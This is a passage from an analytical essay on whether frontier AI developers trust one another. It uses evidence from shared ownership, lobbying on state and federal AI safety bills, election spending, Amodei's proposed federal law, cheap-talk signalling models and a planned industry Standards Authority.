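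The best-known evidence on shared ownership comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that US ticket prices were 3 to 7 percent higher on the average route because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) disputed this, attributing the pattern to the airlines' market shares rather than to who owned them. Even if the first estimate is right, it covers only prices, and only investors with stakes in several competitors, as Amazon and Microsoft have in OpenAI and Anthropic. A company might charge customers more and still build stronger models as fast as it can.

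Microsoft's behavior suggests that a company can hold a large stake in a rival and still compete hard with it. A revised agreement freed Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*), and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own. Google sells Gemini to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants for Claude, and Amazon sells its Nova models. Nobody knows how hard these companies would compete without their stakes, so the stakes may still reduce competition modestly.

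The effect may be small, partly because the people who run Google's AI research don't manage its investments. They may care about building the best model, and Anthropic's share price does little for their careers. If they give the 14 percent stake a quarter of its full weight, it has the effect of a 3.5 percent stake and lowers enmity only from 0.8 to 0.77. Competition for staff also continues, and Anthropic's employees receive a special class of voting stock that they lose if they join a competitor.

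In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the report, the investors received shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power and talent, make it expensive to change suppliers, and give the investors sensitive information. The staff did not measure whether the investors competed less hard as a result.

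Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which confirms part of the concern about information. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as chair of the commission, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

Competition law also limits how much ownership stakes could reduce the intensity of a race. If Google competed less hard because it owned part of Anthropic, the race might become safer, but regulators would see a harm to customers and could try to make Google sell its stake. In the illustration, a developer with enmity of 0.8 needed to own more than a sixth of its rival (about 16.7 percent) before trust could help. Google's stake is capped at 14.99 percent, and a larger one would give regulators more reason to object.

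## Lobbying for and against safety laws

A safety law can change a developer's payoffs more than a minority stake in a rival does, because it binds every company it covers. Developers spend money trying to shape these laws, and outsiders can compare their positions on the same text. A company that helps pass a law also can't change it later on its own, the way it can change a voluntary commitment. Lobbying can therefore reveal more than a pledge, but a company may support a strict law for reasons unrelated to safety or goodwill.

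### When supporting a bill is costly

Supporting a bill costs a developer something only if its support might help the bill pass. Suppose a bill would make every developer open its safety records to an outside auditor. As in the earlier example, this would cost a friendly developer $50 million and a hostile one $700 million. Endorsing the bill earns either type public goodwill worth $20 million.

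If an endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, its expected cost is $0.5 million for the friendly developer and $7 million for the hostile one, so both endorse the bill. If it raises the chance by ten points, the expected costs are $5 million and $70 million, and only the friendly developer endorses the bill. Support is therefore most informative when the outcome is in doubt and the company's opinion can influence it.

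Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature's final vote, while technology trade associations were lobbying against the bill. A year later, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, so its endorsement could influence only the governor's decision to sign them.

### How a company can profit from a rule

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if it also raises its competitors' costs enough. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to a large developer's cost of serving each customer and $4 to its smaller competitors' cost. If they all raise their prices by $3, the large developer earns $2 more from each customer it keeps. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the large developer to lose money first or to drive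 anyone out of business.

Safety rules can easily have this effect because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $50 million compliance program takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 25 percent of the revenue of one that earns $200 million.

A company that supports a rule out of self-interest does best alongside people who want the same rule for better reasons. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more when the stores are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers never have to explain why they want it.

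Within a frontier developer, safety researchers may want a safety law because they fear a catastrophe, while investors may want it because it would burden competitors. The company's public support would look the same whichever motive was behind it. The investors need not be hostile to competitors, since raising competitors' costs can be profitable.

### Where the developers stood

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety protocols, undergo annual audits and face lawsuits by the state over catastrophic harm. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter arguing that the federal government should regulate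 frontier AI. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI had not criticized any of its provisions. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the law on safety frameworks, which also requires developers to report serious incidents. While legislators were debating the bill, OpenAI (2025) urged California not to duplicate federal and European requirements. After it became law, OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it, according to a letter by Matsui (2025) opposing federal attempts to block state AI laws.

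In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized New York's RAISE Act as too broad and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. A company that wanted a law to put startups out of business would probably not make that complaint. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the act after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

The table also covers an Illinois liability bill and federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A dash means the company took no clear public position.

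| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendment | Support | Criticism, then support after amendment | Opposition | Only with a rigorous federal law |
| OpenAI | Opposition | Request for changes, then support once it was law | Support after amendment | Support | Sought it in 2025, and now backs state laws until Congress acts |
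| Google | Opposition | Opposition through a trade association | – | – | Sought it in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposition | Approval once it was law | Opposition through an industry group | – | Sought it in 2025 |
| xAI | Support from Musk | – | – | – | Sued to block a Colorado AI law |

A company's support for a law already in force is weak evidence, because the company has to obey it anyway. Support for an amended bill can be stronger or weaker evidence than it looks, depending on which changes the company asked for. A company that gets the provisions it would find expensive removed can then endorse the rest at little cost.

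A company's silence on a bill is even harder to interpret, because the company may be indifferent or may be leaving the lobbying to a trade association. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reports that companies largely left it to associations when Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025. A developer can then praise safety in public while its membership dues pay for lobbying against a bill. But an association's members often disagree, so its letter is weaker evidence of any one member's position than a letter from that member. Google, Apple and Amazon all belong to the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53.

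### The Illinois liability bill

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444, a bill that would protect a frontier developer from liability if its model contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would need a published safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

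OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable when their models seriously harm children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, described OpenAI's preferred approach as "pretty indefensible".

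The shield would have protected Anthropic too, so Anthropic risked losing that protection by opposing it. But experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic was risking little. Anthropic may also have expected the shield to help OpenAI more, for instance because more people use ChatGPT than Claude.

OpenAI later moved away from its permissive position in Illinois and endorsed another bill there, SB 315, which requires outside audits as well as the kind of reporting that California and New York require. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised.

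### Federal preemption

Developers that disagree about safety can still share an interest in avoiding fifty different sets of state rules. In August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Their shared position is not evidence of how they regarded each other, since preemption would have spared all three from state rules.

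OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025, it asked the federal government to override state laws and proposed a voluntary framework instead (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026, it wanted mandatory federal rules. Its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that states should keep legislating until Congress acts, and that because AI had become much more capable, OpenAI now supported some bills it had declined to endorse.

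The change may be sincere, but OpenAI's plans also served its older aim. Chris Lehane hopes that similar state laws will become a national standard that Congress can adopt, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the tests and danger thresholds the law would need to work. A company that mainly wanted relief from state laws might have written a similar document, though preemption is also much easier to draft than a test for dangerous AI.

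Anthropic said in June 2026 that Congress should not block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). That month, a bipartisan House proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In November, after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut, the trade association CCIA was still leading the industry's campaign to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

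xAI went to court instead. It sued Colorado in April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. A court soon suspended enforcement, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounted. Colorado's law mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems, so the suit doesn't contradict Musk's earlier support for a law about catastrophes.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

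People with large stakes in AI also spent money to elect sympathetic legislators. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), favors lighter regulation and a single national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs that support safety rules.

| | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side |
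|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg Brockman of OpenAI, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million |
| Other money | Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity | $30 million from undisclosed donors |
| Spent on elections by late June | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |

The donors' figures come from the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, and the spending totals, which include allied groups, come from Fortune (2026). Leading the Future had much more left to spend. By June it had raised more than $75 million according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026), or more than $100 million according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). It ended June with $31.5 million after giving $20 million to two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M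 ready for the midterms* (2026). Two of Meta's own committees together had $65 million unspent.

The two sides opposed each other directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, while Public First's groups supported him, and he lost. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by that summer, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost. Apart from Bores, every candidate Public First Action backed had won. Political groups often choose candidates who are likely to win anyway, so these records are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

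In November, Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both AI networks had supported candidates from both parties, so the result was not a clear victory for either network.

Anthropic cannot recover the $20 million it gave Public First Action, so the donation is better evidence of what the company wants than a press release. But it is a twentieth of what a delayed release cost in the earlier example, and it bought influence over laws that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. The donation could have been worthwhile both for a friendly company that wanted safety rules and for a hostile one that hoped the rules would hurt OpenAI. Public First Action also does not have to name its other donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its money comes from people with a stake in a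 particular developer.

Brockman's donation shows even less about OpenAI's attitude to Anthropic, because he gave it personally. But it did put OpenAI in an awkward position. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, the company was endorsing state laws while its president funded a group trying to override them. A rival trying to predict OpenAI's lobbying would have to guess whether the endorsements or the donation better reflected what its leaders wanted.

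### Amodei's plan for legislation

On November 30, 2026, eleven weeks after his September essay, Amodei outlined a possible federal law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
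3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. Companies would wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. Companies could not go past certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

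In a proposal OpenAI published on the same day, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this was an elaborate way to propose no limits. Its principles are vague, but they overlap with the fifth part of Amodei's plan. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact on human control of AI, and Suleyman said in an interview that week that there was no way forward without regulation, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

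All of this came four weeks after an election that made regulation more likely. A company that expects a law has good reason to help write it, whatever it thinks of the law, so support for regulation was then weaker evidence that a company believed in it than it would have been a year earlier.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to serve its own interests, and he had suggested the same of the September proposal. He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that large developers could absorb but the many businesses building small custom models could not. This is essentially Salop and Scheffman's argument. The charge did not depend on the details of the new plan, because Sacks had also made it in 2025, when Clark called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's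 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks preferred to let product liability discipline developers.

Whether Sacks is right about startups depends on which developers the law would cover. In October, he objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross such a threshold. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would avoid much of this problem with a second condition. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to a summary on the technology site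 BestHub. OpenAI likewise wants frontier rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded developers.

Even if the plan burdened startups, that would be poor evidence that frontier developers are hostile to each other. A $50 million compliance program makes no practical difference to Google, and OpenAI would gain as much from weaker startups as Anthropic would. A cost matters to the rivalry between the largest companies when it falls on them unequally.

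### Whether the plan would cost Anthropic more than its rivals

Anthropic could comply with some parts of the plan more easily than its competitors could, because it already meets those requirements. METR's staff have worked inside the company since October, and OpenAI would have to widen its evaluators' access considerably to match that. Companies without evaluators inside would have to bring them in for the first time. Anthropic would also have had reason to propose this requirement if it wanted to burden its rivals.

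The waiting period would slow research at any company that relies heavily on its own AI, but it would not stop a developer from selling a new model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's own model and is very uncertain.

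Which developer loses most from a mandatory wait depends on which models the rule covers. Suppose the leading developer is 180 days ahead, and each wait delays it by 60 days. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, a follower that is catching up doesn't have to wait, and the leader's advantage falls to 120 days after one new model and 60 after two. If the rule covers every model above a fixed level of ability, both companies wait and the lead stays about the same. Amodei's wording, a model "with significantly greater capabilities", could describe either rule. If Anthropic is ahead, the first rule would set it back more than any other developer, while the second would largely preserve its lead.

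Anthropic has begun to accept part of this burden voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to improve the next one. This resembles the version that falls on the leader, but it lasts less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, and Anthropic describes it as an experiment. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

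Lifland's estimates suggest that the 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay, so a rival that judged the two measures by their length would rank them wrongly. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

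Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), so investors did not seem to think the plan would hurt the company. This fits Sacks's theory, since a company that profits from a rule should become more valuable when the rule becomes more likely. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the company's caution or expected Congress to do nothing.

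### Whether disagreement shows enmity

Companies can disagree about a law because they have different beliefs about the danger, different exposure to lawsuits or different business models, so the liability bill and the election spending don't prove that OpenAI and Anthropic are enemies. Meta, for example, has released many models that anyone can download, and Zuckerberg presents wide access as a protection against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A law that makes a developer control its model after release would hurt Meta far more than it would hurt a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, so Meta would have reason to oppose the law even if it wished Anthropic well.

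A developer's position on a single bill rarely shows which of these explanations is right, but its positions on several bills might. There are three developers in the example below: one cares only about its own profit, one is hostile and counts half of its rival's gain as its own loss, and one puts safety first. The effects are in millions of dollars.

| Bill | Effect on the developer | Effect on its rival | Profit only | Hostile | Safety first |
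|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shield that helps both equally | +100 | +100 | Supports | Supports | Opposes |
| Liability shield that helps the rival more | +50 | +300 | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |
| Audit rule that burdens the rival more | −50 | −300 | Opposes | Supports | Supports |
| Waiting period that burdens the developer more | −300 | −50 | Opposes | Opposes | Supports |

A developer is hostile if its position on a law depends on the difference between its own costs and its rival's. It will accept a loss if the rival loses much more, and refuse a benefit if the rival benefits much more. A developer that wants only profit ignores the rival's costs, and one that puts safety first ignores both its own and the rival's. Two companies that support a legal shield that protects them equally may both be hostile.

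Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is consistent with putting safety first, but also with hostility towards OpenAI if the bill's liability shield would have helped OpenAI more. OpenAI's support for the bill is consistent with a concern for profit, and isn't evidence of hostility towards Anthropic, which would have received the same protection. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan don't show which motive Anthropic has either, because they would burden its rivals more.

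The waiting period could test whether Anthropic is friendly, because a hostile leader would not propose a rule that fell mainly on itself. Suppose a friendly leader would back such a rule 40 percent of the time and a hostile one 10 percent. A rival that thought Anthropic was 30 percent likely to be friendly should raise its estimate to 63 percent if Anthropic backs the rule. If Anthropic instead supports a version that makes every developer wait equally, the estimate should barely change, because a hostile leader might back that version almost as often as a friendly one. Rivals will learn more from the definitions Anthropic defends once Congress starts drafting than from the essay.

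Lobbying does not always reveal how a company feels about its rivals. A company can sincerely put safety first and still badly want its rivals to fail. If its convictions about safety decide its position on every bill, it will lobby the same way as one that wishes its rivals well.

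## Signals to rivals, regulators and the public

When Amodei published a plan for a federal law, legislators, investors, the public and OpenAI all read it. One act can inform some of these audiences but not others, because they want to know different things. A regulator wants to know whether a company will follow the rules, while a rival wants to know whether the company wants the rival to fail.

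A regulator can learn more than a rival from seeing a company hire an outside auditor on time, as the 2026 accord requires. Suppose a company that intends to follow the rules has a 95 percent chance of hiring one on time, and a company that intends to evade them has a 40 percent chance. Hiring on time is then about 2.4 times as likely from the company that intends to comply, which helps a regulator distinguish between the two. But a rival trying to judge whether the company is hostile learns almost nothing, because a hostile company would hire an auditor about as readily as a friendly one.

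### How a second listener changes a message

A second audience can make a statement more or less believable, even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and two listeners who each choose an action based on what they believe. The speaker gains or loses something from each listener believing the truth rather than the opposite. A listener can believe a private message only if the speaker would not lose by telling the truth, whichever of the two things is true. A public message reaches both listeners, so whether they can believe it depends on the speaker's combined gain or loss in each case.

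The invented figures below apply this to a developer that knows whether it will slow down or race. They show how much it gains, in millions of dollars, when each audience believes the truth about this.

| Audience | If it will slow down | If it will race | Can the audience believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival, in private | +30 | −30 | No |
| Investors, in private | −20 | +50 | No |
| Rival and investors together | +10 | +20 | Yes |
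| Regulators, in private | +40 | −40 | No |
| All three together | +50 | −20 | No |

Whether it plans to race or slow down, the developer wants its rival to expect a slowdown and its investors to expect a race, so neither can believe what it tells them privately. A developer that plans to race will tell the truth if it addresses both at once, because announcing a slowdown would gain it 30 from the rival but lose it 50 from investors. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

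Regulators also reward an announced slowdown. When they are listening, a racing developer gains 70 by lying and loses 50, so nobody can rely on the announcement. Farrell and Gibbons call it subversion when an extra listener destroys a speaker's credibility. Their model has only two listeners, but the gains and losses can be added up the same way for three.

The example also depends on investors punishing a slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's November essay, so investors may do little to keep developers honest about pacing.

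Farrell and Gibbons gave the example of a company that wants to discourage a competitor from entering its market and also needs to raise money. If the money matters more, the company's public statements can be truthful and the competitor can learn from them. If keeping the competitor out matters more, investors cannot trust the statements. Similarly, heads of state who had to negotiate in public might offer only "vacuous posturing". Rival developers may therefore have good reasons to discuss safety privately.

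A speaker can also benefit from being vague. In another of their examples, a boss who will promote one of two employees keeps both from leaving by not saying which. A vague developer could likewise leave its rival hoping for a slowdown and its investors hoping for a race. This may be one reason the chief executives who welcomed Amodei's September essay gave no dates or limits.

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the model with 48 Princeton students. In a game designed to produce mutual discipline, senders told the truth 43 percent of the time to one receiver in private and 62.5 percent of the time to the other, but 94 percent of the time when both were listening. In the subversion game, adding a receiver with opposed interests cut truth-telling from 97 to 80 percent. Senders behaved as the theory predicted in all ten comparisons of private and public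 messages, and receivers did in eight.

Battaglini and Makarov had students play a game in which one receiver's interests matched the sender's and the other's conflicted with them. Addressing both receivers in public gave the sender good reason to be honest, and senders told the truth 92 percent of the time. Yet the receiver with conflicting interests acted on the message only 17 percent of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggested that these receivers focused on their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver. A developer could similarly dismiss a competitor's honest public statement by overlooking the investors or customers who gave the competitor reason to tell the truth. The students tended to make fewer mistakes with practice, but developers may not get many chances to practice.

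### Self-regulation to forestall law

Companies can also regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled an industry facing a public that could campaign for a law, but only at considerable expense. The industry can prevent the campaign by voluntarily giving the public enough of what it wants.

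In an illustrative case, a law is worth $100 million to the public and would cost the industry $80 million, while campaigning for it would cost the public $60 million. The public would campaign and be $40 million better off. If the companies first adopt measures worth slightly more than $40 million to the public, the law would add less than the $60 million cost of the campaign, so the public would not campaign. If those measures cost the companies $20 million, the companies save $60 million compared with the law, and the public is no worse off than if it had fought for the law.

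Maxwell and his co-authors also examined releases of toxic chemicals by US companies. Using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, they found that a greater threat led companies to release less. Self-regulation of this kind can therefore produce real improvements, but the public has to be able to judge what the measures are worth. If the companies in the example passed off measures worth $10 million as worth $41 million, the public would lose $30 million by not campaigning.

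Competing AI companies can work together to prevent a law without trusting or liking each other, because the law would bind them all and each gains if they prevent it. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum launched it days after promising the White House a body of that kind. A shared interest in preventing legislation explains this at least as well as trust does.

### Three explanations for cooperation

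The earlier calculations compared a friendly sender with a hostile one. Bayes' rule also works when an observer sees two rivals cooperating and compares three main reasons for it: they trust each other, they want to please regulators, or they want a joint advantage over other companies. To update the probability of each reason, the observer multiplies its initial probability by the chance that it would have led to the cooperation, then divides by the sum of the three products.

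The figures in the table are illustrative. The public act might be launching a safety body at a press conference, and the private act might be showing a rival an unreported security failure, which the rival could leak.

| Main reason | Initial probability | Chance of the public act | Probability after it | Chance of the private act | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
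| Pleasing regulators | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Joint advantage | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The public act barely changes the probability of trust, which starts at 0.30 and is (0.30 × 0.80) / 0.81 ≈ 0.30 afterward. The private act raises it to 0.12 / 0.165 ≈ 0.73. The private act is much stronger evidence of trust, even though companies that trust each other would do it only half as often as the public act.

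The result depends heavily on whether the private act is really private. A company that expects the story to leak can use a confidential gesture to impress regulators. If this raises the chance that a company wanting to please regulators performs the private act from 0.05 to 0.20, the probability of trust after the act is only 50 percent. Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should infer when a speaker says privately what the speaker could have announced publicly, and noted that the choice itself might be informative.

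### Tests for the intended audience

Observers rarely know these probabilities, but five questions can help them judge whom an act is for.

| Question | Answer that favors trust | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Would the companies do it unseen? | They did it before anyone outside knew | They may have expected a leak, or told officials privately |
| Did it follow a threat of regulation? | No, or it continued after the threat had passed | Friendly companies also respond to threats, and a new one may be coming |
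| Can the rival verify it? | Yes, without relying on the company's word | A company may allow checks only where it has nothing to hide |
| Who is excluded? | Nobody who meets the same standard | A small group may simply be easier to organize |
| Does it last once attention fades? | Yes, with its budget and powers intact | A body that costs little and does little can last for years |

Verification is often the hardest part to arrange. Brundage (2026) warned that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. A company's report may satisfy a regulator, but a rival that would lose the race if the report were false needs better evidence.

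### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up, is a good case for these tests. It began with a proposal for a body under government supervision.

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a US body to test the most capable models. The model for it was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices US stockbrokers, who pay for it, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) set out the main features:

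- Developers would pay for the body, but independent members would form a majority of its board.
- They would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities.
- Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the United States, whatever their country of origin.
- The body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

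Amodei proposed a stronger arrangement, a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Altman and Musk both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). David Sacks, who usually opposes such rules, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. A company could support the plan for the same reason, which is close to the one in the model by Maxwell and his co-authors.

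Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The Securities and Exchange Commission would have supervised the new body. Stan reported that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese account of reporting by The Information (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

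Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

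李 lists four planned tasks:

1. Support tests by third parties before a model's release.
2. Set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Define how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.
4. Certify independent auditors.

The companies had not decided who could join the Authority or whether it would test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's testing center. According to Stan, they also had not announced what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The working group had not approached everyone on its list.

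There was no public sign by December 5, 2026 that the Authority had launched. Unless it starts work very soon, the companies will have to hire the auditors that the White House accord requires before the Authority can certify any auditors.

### What the tests suggest

The private talks are mild evidence of trust. Rivals exchanged ideas for weeks before the public knew, and none could be sure the others would not leak. But Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and European officials as well as other developers, so the talks could have been a way to court governments.

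The plan also followed a threat of regulation. In June, the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic took two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and argued that Washington needed a more robust system than improvised orders. A company that did not care about its rivals would have had the same reason to want predictable rules.

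The companies kept working together after the federal plan stalled. On September 14, Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and the next day Chris Lehane said that OpenAI was still working with the other two. This suggests that they wanted more than to head off an executive order. They still had reason to signal to government, though, because the White House had asked them to agree on standards and the midterm elections could produce a Congress keener on regulation.

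A rival's ability to verify anything depends on powers that the companies have not agreed on. Independent tests and certified auditors could give Google evidence about OpenAI that OpenAI's own reports could not. Rules requiring companies to report incidents would help less, because a company that hides an incident also hides that it broke the rules.

The charge of exclusion comes mainly from smaller developers. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Lehane defended the cooperation by comparing it to the airline industry, where companies help each other on safety, and said the AI developers' cooperation needed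 no exemption from competition law (Claims Journal).

According to 李, the working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. This exclusion would spare them a burden, so it is poor evidence of a cartel. Their exclusion from writing the standards is more serious. If Meta's models later crossed the threshold, Meta would have to follow rules written by three competitors, who would also have set the threshold. The companies could weaken the cartel charge by giving outsiders a majority on the board, as Hassabis proposed.

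Nobody yet knows whether the Authority will last, but its first years would be useful evidence of the companies' motives if Washington lost interest. Suppose the companies kept it well funded and let it penalize them after the threat of legislation had faded. The probability of this might be 0.6 if trust was their main reason, 0.1 if they had wanted to please regulators, and 0.3 if they wanted a joint advantage. Starting from the earlier table's probabilities after the public act, this would raise the probability that trust was the main reason from 30 to 64 percent. The Authority's mere survival would be much weaker evidence, because the companies would give up little by keeping a weak body.

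### Whether the motive matters

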